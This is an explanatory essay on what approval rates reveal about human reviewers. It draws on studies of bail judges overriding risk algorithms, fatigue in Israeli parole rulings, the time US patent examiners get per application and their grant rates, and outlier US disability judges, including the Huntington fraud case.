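If all judges ranked defendants in the same order, the extra people lenient judges release would be the safest of those strict judges detain. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested this on roughly 750,000 bail decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on data from released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, and sorted the judges into five groups by leniency.

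Nobody knows how detained people would have behaved if released, so the researchers began with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. They removed the ones the program rated riskiest until the share still free matched that of a stricter group of judges. They could then compare the program's choice of whom else to detain with the stricter judges' choice, using only people whose outcomes they knew.

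The extra people whom lenient judges released came from the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the lowest-risk defendants whom stricter judges detained. Stricter judges could have prevented the same number of failures to appear by detaining about half as many extra people. Judges also released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

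A judge might have good reasons for releasing someone who looks dangerous on paper, such as a relative in court who promises to bring them back. But if judges had usually been right about such people, the ones they released would have turned up in court. The paper's best-known estimates are less secure, because they depend on estimating how people whom the judges detained would have behaved if released. By these estimates, following the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

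A later study by Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York bail judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported. Because that figure is a minimum, some of the other judges may make such mistakes too.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In many courts the judge now sees an algorithm's risk score and recommendation before deciding. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang asked whether judges improve on the algorithm when they overrule it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scores each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, using facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends detention only for the roughly 16% who score 6.

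Judges went against the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge may overrule the algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient, or because they rank defendants' risk differently. Angelova and colleagues separated these reasons by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the study compares misconduct among them with misconduct among the 80% the algorithm scores as safest. The misconduct rates will be the same if the judge only prefers a different release rate. The judge's rate will be lower if they rank risk better than the algorithm does, and higher if they rank it worse.

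When a judge detained people whom the algorithm would have released, comparing the two requires knowing how those people would have behaved if released. Without further assumptions about that behavior, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

The researchers used the rota to narrow this down. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted, for each judge, the share released against the misconduct rate among those released. Because every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, the points show how misconduct changes as judges release a larger share. The researchers drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where the misconduct rate among those released is the rate for the whole group. They estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% if judges released all defendants, and 13.8% if they released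 those the algorithm recommended releasing. They repeated this for other cut-off scores to cover the range of the judges' release rates. The approach does not need monotonicity.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and 10% did better. Both figures also appear in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate has a standard error of 14 points.

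A judge does worse than chance by detaining safe people at a higher rate than dangerous ones. The paper's averages give a rough catch rate and false rejection rate. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, which is 13.2 of every 100 people arrested. If 14.7 in 100 would have committed misconduct had everyone been released, the judges stopped only 1.5 of them, a catch rate of about 10%. They also detained 15.5 of the 85.3 who would not have committed misconduct, a false rejection rate of about 18%. The 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7%, the two rates would be about 16% and 17%, roughly what detaining people at random would produce.

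The paper also observes that if judges released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would fall from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would be released, the number committing misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 in every 100 arrested, so the lower rate does not show that detention prevents no misconduct.

The reliability of the 90% figure depends mainly on the extended line. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, and assumed the most favourable outcomes for the judges beyond that, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm. The figure was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, to allow for the possibility that judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates. The city's law also supports the comparison, because it requires bail judges to consider only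 the risk of misconduct. Where reviewers may pursue several aims, as in criminal sentencing, doing worse than an algorithm on one of them would prove much less.

### Why the override rate doesn't show who overrides well

Suppose three judges each decide the cases of the same 1,000 defendants, with the same shares of misconduct as in the city. The algorithm recommends releasing 840, of whom 116 would commit misconduct if released, and detaining 160, of whom 31 would. Each judge detains 100 of the 840 and releases 80 of the 160, so each overrides the algorithm in 18% of cases and releases 82% of defendants.

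| Judge | Would commit misconduct, among the 100 extra people detained | Would commit misconduct, among the 80 extra people released | Misconduct among all released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees something the algorithm misses | 30 | 8 | 11.5% |
| Overrides at random | 14 | 16 | 14.4% |
| Swayed by misleading details | 5 | 20 | 16.0% |

The algorithm would have had about 13.8% at the same release rate. Only the first judge does better, and neither the override rate nor the release rate shows this.

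Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant link between how often a judge overrode the algorithm and how well the judge did. Better and worse judges overrode it at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, which ran from just above 70% to over 95%. Lenient judges had no more misconduct among the people they released than strict judges did, though they should have had more if strict judges had been detaining the riskiest people first.

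An override isn't always the judge's choice, either. The study counted people as detained if they could not pay the bail the judge had set. If a judge set a modest sum, expecting the defendant to pay it, but the defendant's family had no money, the study would record the judge as overruling a recommendation to release.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not. Judges decide from a written report, usually before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, and the report mentions details such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on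 release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct among those they released.

Judges' skill at overriding the algorithm was fairly stable. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, those whose first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's averaged 0.69 points above it in the second half. But the researchers warn that their estimates are usually too imprecise to grade a single judge. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree did not reliably predict which judges were better. The one exception was that former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. That result was just statistically significant, and with so many traits tested, it could easily be luck.

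If a court ordered judges to follow the algorithm, most of these judges would make better decisions, but the order would also prevent overrides by the one judge in ten who does better than the algorithm. A limit on the override rate would have the same drawback, since the better judges override as often as the others.

### A recommendation that adds no information

Before June 2011, judges in Kentucky already had a risk level for each defendant: low, moderate or high. A new policy then added a recommendation that judges not demand money for release from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The state still calculated risk levels the same way, so if judges used algorithms only for information, their decisions should have stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk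 defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, whose recommendation had not changed.

Part of that rise may have come from the policy's other requirement, that judges consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Albright compared the jump in bail decisions there before and after the policy, and estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a risk level to see that such people are low risk, yet lenient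 decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for them too.

Albright suggests that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face criticism, but nobody can tell when a judge detains someone who would not have committed one. Once a policy recommends release, a judge who follows it can share the blame with its designers. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the study did not measure blame or fear of it. It tested a model in which recommendations either inform judges or reduce the consequences they face for mistakes, so evidence against the first supports the second only if there are no other explanations. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because agreeing took less effort, or because they took it as an instruction from the court system.

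Other evidence also suggests that recommendations themselves affect decisions, whatever the reason. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence, judges' sentences followed the mistake. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, although the risk score also rose by a step there.

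In Kentucky, the approval rate rose sharply even though the mix of defendants and the information judges had about them stayed the same. Someone who saw only the approval rate might have concluded that judges had become careless or that defendants had become safer. An approval rate depends partly on which mistakes reviewers expect to be blamed for, so a manager can change it without changing how carefully anyone works.

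### The hungry judge

The best-known evidence that judges' approval rates reflect their state of mind comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and the rest were mainly on changes to the conditions of parole or imprisonment. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with a late-morning snack break and a lunch break dividing the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session and returned to about 65% after a break.

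The researchers interpreted this as mental fatigue. Refusing is the default decision for a parole judge, since it leaves the prisoner where they are. It also takes less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and had written verdicts about twice as long as those for refusals, which took 5.2 minutes. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier imprisonments and whether a rehabilitation programme was available. All eight judges ruled favourably more often at the start of a session than at the end.

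The drop in approvals was less extreme than the famous graph suggests. In their supplement, Danziger and colleagues reported that it was about 45 percentage points, not 65, if they plotted only 80% of each session's cases. Nearly half of the refusals were postponements, usually for about a month, which they counted as refusals because the prisoner stayed in prison. They also had no direct measure of the judges' fatigue. The number of cases already decided predicted rulings better than the minutes elapsed did, which fits the idea that making decisions tired the judges, but the two were so closely related that their effects are hard to separate.

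### Who came last, and when the judge stopped

Fatigue explains the drop only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and replied in 2011 that the order was not random. Boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within a session prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso answered that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. But Glöckner pointed out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they did not report whether it remained as large.

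Glöckner also showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the same graph, because favourable rulings take longer. Suppose a judge wants to stop after about an hour and won't start a case that looks too long to finish. With five minutes left, the judge can still fit in 46% of the cases that will end in refusal but only 12% of those that will end favourably. If 36% of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, only about 13% of the cases short enough to fit will be favourable ones, so most rulings near the end of the session will be refusals. The longer case waits until after the break, which raises the share of favourable rulings at the start of the next session.

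Favourable rulings tend to take longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting long cases near the end of a session will grant fewer requests there. In a simulation of 10,000 cases in random order, such a judge's rate of favourable rulings fell steeply within each session, though each decision was correct. The judge doesn't need to foresee the ruling, only roughly how long the case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues also left the last 5% of cases out of their graph to avoid tiny samples. The last case in a session tends to be long, so this removed more favourable rulings than refusals and made the fall look steeper. In a simulation where each ruling also slightly resembled the one before it, leaving out these cases produced a fall of roughly 15 percentage points, even for judges with no idea how long the next case would take.

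The simulated sessions started at about 45% favourable rulings, not the observed 65%. The simulation also doesn't easily explain why the first cases of the morning did so well, since a judge is unlikely to hold a long case over to another day. It requires judges to know something about the next case, and Danziger and colleagues wrote that judges did not. Glöckner concluded that scheduling could explain a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on how much judges could tell in advance. He still thought any effect of fatigue must be small, partly because a replication of the laboratory research on mental depletion, with 23 laboratories and 2,142 participants, had found an effect close to zero.

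### What survives

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) reports new data on 804 rulings from the same parole setting in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The chance of parole fell from about 60% for the first cases after a break to around 30% for the last. After controlling for the judge, the session, the day and the facts of the case, each place further back in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points (standard error 0.3). The researchers kept the last cases of each session, so the 5% problem does not arise.

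They also found that prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, as the critics had argued, but the decline persisted both among prisoners with a lawyer and among those without one. The other 11 characteristics they checked, including the number of earlier imprisonments and behaviour in prison, did not vary systematically with the order of the hearings. They tested several predictions of the scheduling explanation and found little sign that it was the main cause.

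This is better evidence than the original study, but two of its four authors also wrote that study, and a confidentiality agreement prevents them from sharing the data. Accounts also differ on what determined the order of hearings. Danziger and colleagues wrote that, with rare exceptions, it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. Meier and colleagues cite officials who said that the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers ran late, and only about 40% of prisoners in their data had a lawyer. If the order did depend on when lawyers arrived, the prisoners heard last may have differed from the rest in other ways.

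A decline of perhaps 30 points within a session therefore looks real, though part of it may still come from the order in which cases were heard. Its cause is uncertain. Meier and colleagues list hunger, mood and general tiredness as alternatives to fatigue from deciding, and cite a study of asylum judges in which earlier applicants fared worse. A judge's overall approval rate would not show such a decline, because it averages the generous start of each session with the harsh end. Comparing a judge's early and late cases is more informative than comparing two judges, since a judge's skill and views about which mistake is worse should change little within a session. But this comparison requires that the order of cases be unrelated to their merits.

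Refusing parole to prisoners because they came late in the session may have made them more likely to end up back in prison. Meier and colleagues treated a prisoner's place in the queue as an accident that made release more or less likely, as economists do with a judge's leniency. For prisoners whose release depended on their place in the queue, they estimated that each percentage point added to the chance of parole cut the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.26. This estimate assumes that the order affected prisoners only through the parole decision.

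## Examination time and the grant rates of patent examiners

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) sets the number of hours an examiner has for each patent application and reduces it with each promotion. Researchers can therefore study how the same examiner handles similar applications with less and less time.

### How an examiner decides

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the patent would stop others from making or selling. The examiner searches the prior art (earlier patents, applications and publications) and sends the applicant a first office action, a letter that accepts or rejects the claims. Most applicants get at least one rejection, and they reply by arguing or narrowing their claims. The examiner then allows the patent or issues a "final" rejection.

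Even a final rejection does not end a patent application, because the applicant can request another round of examination or file the invention again as a new application. A rejected application ends only when the applicant abandons it. Researchers therefore count abandoned applications as rejections, although some applicants abandon theirs for other reasons, such as going out of business.

An examiner can reject a claim if the invention is a kind of thing the law does not allow patents on, is not new, is obvious, or is badly described in the application. The law presumes that an application is sound, so an examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent.

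Obviousness usually takes the most work to show. An examiner can reject an invention as not new by finding one earlier document that already covers it, but to reject it as obvious, the examiner often has to piece together several documents that each cover a part and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Intellectual Property* (2025) that examiners have about 20 hours per application on average, and that the search for earlier documents can take half of that.

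The credit system has also favoured quick decisions. When Lemley and Sampat described it, examiners earned credit towards promotions and bonuses for a first office action and for closing a case by grant or abandonment, but nothing extra for a longer search or a final rejection. An examiner who granted a patent straight away therefore earned both credits at once, while one who rejected the application had to wait for the applicant to give up before earning the second.

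### Experienced examiners grant more

Lemley and Sampat followed applications from January 2001, and 9,744 of them had ended in a patent or an abandonment by June 2008. Within the same technical field, examiners with at least eight years at the office were 11 percentage points more likely to grant a patent than newcomers.

Lemley and Sampat also estimated how hard each examiner searched. A US patent lists the prior art considered and shows whether the applicant or the examiner supplied each item. They used the share of earlier patents on these lists that the examiner supplied, which averaged 44%. Among examiners of equal experience, replacing one who supplied 14% with one who supplied 75% would lower the grant rate by about 8 percentage points. The share was about 10 percentage points lower for the most experienced examiners than for newcomers.

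About 19% of the granted patents were approved without any rejection, and veterans were 13 percentage points more likely than newcomers to grant a patent this way. Because these approvals didn't involve negotiating the applicant down to a narrower patent, the gap is evidence against one possible explanation for why veterans search less, which is that they are quicker to see which part of an invention deserves a patent and then negotiate the applicant down to it.

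The European Patent Office had also received 2,761 of the applications. Among those it granted, newcomers and veterans at the US office were about equally likely to grant. Among those that failed in Europe, veterans were 11 percentage points more likely to grant than newcomers. If Europe was usually right, veterans caught a smaller share of the bad applications than newcomers did and wrongly rejected about the same share of the good ones. Lemley and Sampat were reluctant to assume that, since critics accuse the European office of laxity too.

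Veteran examiners could also be more lenient without anyone changing with experience, if the most thorough examiners leave early for better jobs. Lemley and Sampat checked this by identifying the fifth of their examiners who had left by the end of 2006. The leavers had searched slightly more than colleagues with similar experience, but their grant rate was only 0.4 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.3. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because many colleagues of the 2001 veterans had left before the study began. To settle the question, researchers had to follow the same examiners over time.

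### The same examiner with fewer hours

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, compared examiners' grant rates across pay grades, using 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. They took each examiner's pay grade and years of service from staff lists obtained through freedom of information requests. The table gives the hours allocated per application in two fields and the change in an examiner's grant rate since grade 7.

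| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Change in grant rate (points) | Change after adjusting for years of experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| 13, may sign first actions | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
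| 14, may sign everything | 23.4 | 10.2 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

Examiners at grade 14 have about half as much time per application as at grade 7, and their grant rates are 9 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on the method. The 9-point estimate comes from following only examiners who rose from grade 7 to grade 14 during the study. Frakes and Wasserman calculated that if all examiners had as much time as those at grade 7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, which would mean roughly 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

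Examiners also seemed to do less of the time-consuming work. Between grades 7 and 14, the share of prior art that they supplied themselves fell by 4 percentage points, compared with a study-wide average of about 55%. Obviousness rejections fell by 4.4 points as a share of all rejections, compared with an average of about 45%. These changes are small next to the rise in grants, but both measures are crude. The first covers only applications that became patents, and the second treats a rejection that is easy to overcome the same as one that ends the application.

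### Promotion changes more than the hours

Examiners gain experience as they are promoted, so the extra grants could come from experience rather than from less time per application. The two are hard to separate because an examiner's experience grows by one year with each calendar year. A study that adjusts for the examiner and the year therefore cannot separately estimate the effect of each extra year of service. Frakes and Wasserman grouped experience into two-year blocks, which leaves some variation in experience that the examiner and the year don't determine. They also relied on promotions not following a fixed schedule, especially from grade 12 upwards, where many examiners spend several years in one grade.

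The most persuasive evidence is that an examiner's grant rate jumped on reaching a new grade, then eventually drifted down for those who stayed there. Examiners with nine or more years at grade 14 had grant rates about 7 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If experience alone made examiners lenient, their grant rates should have kept rising. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to write better rejections, until a promotion leaves them less time to do so. The evidence is weaker for the lower grades, because only 16% of examiners stayed at grade 7 for more than a year.

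Signing authority is harder to rule out. A senior colleague must approve a junior examiner's work. The second-to-last promotion in the table lets examiners sign their own initial office actions, and the last lets them sign everything else, so both promotions reduce hours and supervision at the same time. Frakes and Wasserman point out that grants also rose after the earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision.

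The table only partly supports that argument. In artificial intelligence, the last two promotions account for about a quarter of the proportional cut in hours. In the first estimate, they account for 5.5 points of the 19-point rise, roughly in line with their share of the cut. But after the adjustment for experience, they account for 5.8 of 10.8 points, more than half. Some of the rise may therefore come from working unsupervised, though the adjusted estimates are least reliable at the low grades, where promotions come almost every year.

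Supervisors may also informally relax their oversight as an examiner becomes more senior. Frakes and Wasserman reply that obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds, which suggests that examiners were short of time rather than idle. This is not decisive, because an idle examiner would also drop the most laborious work first. The drift in grant rates between promotions is a better reply, because supervisors could only produce it by relaxing on the day of a promotion and then slowly tightening up again.

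### Were the extra patents bad ones?

Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time make the right decision on average, which would make the extra patents mistakes. To test this, they looked at what happened to the patents after they were granted.

Owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force. They were 22 percentage points less likely to renew a patent after four years if the examiner had granted it at grade 14 rather than at grade 7, and 42 points less likely after eight years. Frakes and Wasserman infer that the extra patents granted at the higher grade are worse than average, since adding them lowered the average renewal rate.

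The fall in the renewal rate is too large for the extra patents to explain all of it. The study's figures imply that an office working with grade 7 hours would grant about 54% of applications, and one working with grade 14 hours about 73%, so roughly a quarter of the second office's patents would be extra ones. Even if every extra patent lapsed and the others were renewed at the same rate as before, the renewal rate could fall by only about 26 points. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a difference in the applications or in how the study adjusted for the passing years.

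Renewal also measures whether a patent is worth its fees, not whether the office should have granted it. An owner may drop a valid patent on a product that nobody buys. Citations by later patents have the same weakness, and they changed much less across grades. Patents from grade 14 received about as many citations as patents from grade 7, though fewer than patents from grades 11 and 12.

A second opinion on the same invention is better evidence of an examiner's care than a grant rate alone. Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, studied US drug patents whose owners had also applied in Europe, where examiners work in teams, have more time and apply similar legal standards. They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from secondary patents, which cover features such as the dose or whether the drug is a capsule or a cream. An examiner can search for a chemical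 structure fairly easily, but deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes longer. If lack of time is the problem, it should therefore mainly affect secondary patents.

They compared the patents that examiners granted in the year before a promotion with those from the year after. The share of secondary patents also allowed in Europe, which averaged 86% over the two years, fell by 9.7 percentage points (standard error 2.1). For active ingredients, the share fell by 2.3 points (standard error 1.6), though this sample had only 162 patents. The decline began only at the promotion, and it was smaller where the US examiner might have been able to read the European search report first.

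But the share of secondary patents that Europe also allowed gradually rose again within about a year, even though the hours stayed short. Examiners may have learned to work within the new limit, or they may have been especially careful while hoping for promotion and relaxed once they had it. Frakes and Wasserman found little link between how often Europe agreed with an examiner and how quickly that examiner was promoted, so extra care would not have been a good way to win promotion.

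A change in February 2010 offers better evidence because it was unrelated to promotion, so neither new signing authority nor relief at being promoted can explain what followed. The US patent office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application. The European Patent Office then agreed with a larger share of the secondary patents that US examiners granted, while its agreement on active-ingredient patents did not change.

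These findings make it likely that short hours lead examiners to grant some drug patents that they would otherwise reject. The evidence is weaker for other fields, and European examiners make mistakes too. The findings also cover only patents that the US office granted, so they cannot show whether examiners with more time wrongly reject more good applications. Lemley and Sampat's comparison of newcomers and veterans is some reassurance, since newcomers have more hours and did not reject noticeably more of the applications that Europe granted.

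The patent office may be right to hurry examiners even if they grant bad patents as a result. Few patents are important enough to fight over, so it may be cheaper to leave the bad ones to the courts. Frakes and Wasserman tested this for drugs by estimating what would happen if examiners had 50% more time for secondary applications. The extra time would cost the office about $20 million a year and save about $32 million in lawsuits, with a margin of error from $4 million to $46 million. Earlier competition from generic drugs would save patients far more, but it could discourage companies from developing new drugs, and the researchers did not determine how much.

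Court decisions seem like the most direct test of whether a patent was valid, but few patents reach court. People filed about 3,900 patent lawsuits in 2024, while the patent office granted about 365,000 patents. GAO cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid, but this does not mean that 40% of all patents are bad. According to the patent office, a company accused of copying a strong patent often pays for a licence, so weaker patents may be more likely to reach a judge. Bad patents that nobody uses are unlikely to be litigated, and lawsuits over granted patents cannot reveal applications that examiners wrongly rejected.

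### Why the overall grant rate rose

The grant rate rose when the patent office gave examiners more time, whereas it should have fallen if short hours were the main influence on it. Crouch (2026), who writes the patent law blog Patently-O, tracked published applications by filing date and divided the number that became patents by the number that had either become patents or been abandoned. The rate fell from about 71% for applications filed in 2001 to 59% for those filed in May 2006, then rose to 67% for 2010, 74% for 2015 and 82% for early 2020.

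The office added the two hours in 2010, in the middle of this climb. In 2019 it raised examination time again, by about 9% on average, according to GAO. Examiners decided most applications from early 2020 after that increase, and they granted a larger share of them than in any earlier period in Crouch's series.

This doesn't contradict the promotion study, because the expected effect is small. Six promotions raised grant rates by 9 to 19 points in total, and each cut the hours by about a tenth. At that rate, 9% more time should lower the grant rate by roughly 1.5 to 3 points. Other influences moved the overall rate by 23 points, which could easily hide such an effect. GAO reports that the office never rigorously evaluated whether the extra time affected how well examiners' decisions complied with the law.

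One of those influences may be the applications. Applicants may have learned to write better ones or stopped filing weak ones, and court rulings can change what counts as patentable. Any of these would change the base rate even if examiners worked just as carefully as before.

An office's grant rate also depends on its mix of new and senior examiners. In Lemley and Sampat's data, more than 60% of examiners in computing were newcomers, and computing had the lowest grant rate of any field. An office's grant rate will tend to fall for a while after it hires many people and rise as its staff become more senior, even if examiners with the same number of hours decide as they did before.

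Managers can also have reason to want more grants, because granting an application sooner prevents repeat filings and shortens a long queue. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), found that when the office was short of resources, it raised its grant rate more in fields where applicants often refile, such as software and medical instruments, than in others. Such a rise would reflect a lower standard across the office, or a more selective approach to contesting applications, rather than carelessness by individual examiners.

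The grant rate also depends on how applicants refile. Suppose an examiner rejects an application, and the inventor abandons it, files a new one and gets a patent. The records show one abandonment and one grant, a rate of 50%. If the inventor had instead requested continued examination of the original application and got the same patent, the records would show one grant out of one, a rate of 100%. Frakes and Wasserman noted in 2014 that requests for continued examination had become the more common route. A shift toward that route raises the measured grant rate even if inventors end up with the same patents.

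The grant rate also depends on which date is used to group applications. Crouch's *The Real-Time View* grouped them by the month in which they were patented or abandoned, and reported in March 2026 that the rate had dipped to 75%. This is consistent with the 82% rate for applications filed in early 2020, because the 75% covers applications filed in several different years. Crouch's *The Third Way* grouped them by the date of the examiner's last decision, which removes the delay before an applicant pays the final fee or gives up. It plotted the results against the terms of the office's directors, because this grouping shows most directly how policy affects decisions.

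More official time may not mean more careful examination, either. The number of issued US patents grew from just under 9 million at the start of 2015 to more than 12 million in 2024, so an examiner with 9% more time has far more to search. GAO held six discussion groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. In most groups, examiners said they often did not finish a thorough search, and in all of them some said they worked unpaid hours or during paid leave to meet their targets. An examiner who was already working two unpaid hours might use two extra official hours to replace them instead of searching longer.

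### The higher targets of October 2025

The office raised its demands on examiners again for the financial year that began in October 2025. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), an examiner must now meet 100% of the production target, up from 95%, to earn a "fully successful" rating. Someone who had been producing exactly 95% has to finish about 5% more work in the same hours. Examiners at grade 15, the highest, must produce about 7% more than before.

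Production now counts for 40% of an examiner's rating instead of 30%. Examiners also get less extra time for some tasks. For example, they used to get an extra hour for considering at least ten pages of the applicant's lists of prior art, but now the lists must contain at least 50 references.

The same plan requires supervisors to examine at least four of each examiner's office actions in depth every quarter, up from two, and to check every first action by examiners with signing authority before it goes out. It also raises the weight of quality in the rating from 30% to 40%. The production target should push grant rates up if short hours raise them, while the new checks should push them down if freedom from supervision raises them. Because the office introduced both changes together, their effects cannot be separated in the overall grant rate.

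The aim was to shorten the queue of applications waiting for a first examination. Squires (2026), the USPTO's director, told Congress that the queue had fallen from almost 838,000 in January 2025 to 788,229 at the end of September, and that his target for September 2026 was about 688,000. *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026), published by the patent owners' association IPO, gives a figure of 776,995 for 6 April. It also reports that examiners had issued more first actions since October than the office had received new applications, which had not happened within a financial year for nearly a decade. The USPTO also said that it was exceeding its own quality targets.

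In *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026), GAO warned that the effort to cut the application backlog put both the quality of examination and the retention of examiners at risk. The auditors thought heavier workloads might have led more examiners to leave, according to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*. Brachmann (2026), in *GAO Report*, described the office's goals as unsustainable if the strain and departures continue. Departures would also change the mix of examiners, and with it the grant rate.

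In March 2026, Crouch reported a dip to 75%. Shorter hours alone would produce a rise, but it is too early to attribute the dip to the new rules. Applicants have up to six months to respond to a final rejection, so some of the abandonments in early 2026 followed rejections from before October 2025.

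## Extreme approval rates: disability judges and the US surveillance court

The patent office's grant rate moves by a few percentage points at a time, and many things besides careless examiners can explain changes that small. It is harder to explain why a reviewer approves almost everything or almost nothing, so managers, journalists and politicians tend to treat an extreme rate as a warning sign. They have done so with the judges who decide US disability claims and with the court that authorises surveillance of suspected foreign agents.

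### From 8.6% to 99.7%

People who are too ill to work can claim monthly benefits from the US Social Security Administration (SSA). If the agency refuses twice, they can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the agency but must decide independently. The agency calls a judge's approval rate the allowance rate and excludes dismissed cases, such as those the claimant withdrew. *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012), by the SSA's internal auditors, the Office of the Inspector General, covers the 1,256 judges who closed at least 200 cases in the 2010 financial year. They approved 67% of claims on average, with individual rates ranging from 8.6% to 99.7%.

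The judge with the highest approval rate, in Kingsport, Tennessee, refused two of 750 claims. The other judges in that office approved about 74%. If this judge's long-run rate had also been 74%, the rate over 750 cases would rarely have differed from it by more than three points, so luck cannot explain a gap of 25 points.

Differences among claimants are also an unlikely explanation. Agency policy is to assign cases within each hearing office by rotation, oldest first, so judges in the same office should get a similar mix. In one Dallas-region office, one judge approved 9% of claims and another 95%. If the Kingsport judge's colleagues were right about how many claims to refuse, which nobody had checked, the bound on the catch rate means that this judge stopped at most about one bad claim in a hundred.

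Approving a claim is also less work than refusing it. The agency estimated that a fully favourable decision takes about four hours to write and a refusal about eight. It expected judges to close 500 to 700 cases a year, and seven judges told the auditors that pressure to do so may have led colleagues to approve more claims. Nine of the 12 judges with the highest approval rates decided more cases than their average colleague.

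### The judge and the lawyer

David Daugherty, a judge in Huntington, West Virginia, decided nearly 1,300 cases in 2010 and refused four. In the first half of the 2011 financial year he approved all 729 of his cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Lenient Social Security Judge Resigns Amid Investigations Into His Conduct*. He denied wrongdoing and said that lawyers had learned what information would automatically win a case.

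The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Agency Actions After the Huntington Fraud Scheme* (2020) describes the fraud behind the rate. From 2004, Daugherty assigned himself cases brought by Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer. He told Conn which ones he planned to decide the following month and asked for medical evidence, whether or not the claimants were disabled. A psychologist signed forms that Conn had already filled in. Conn paid Daugherty more than $609,000 and collected over $7 million in fees. Daugherty was sentenced to four years in prison, the psychologist to 25, and Conn, who fled the country before his sentencing, to 27 in total.

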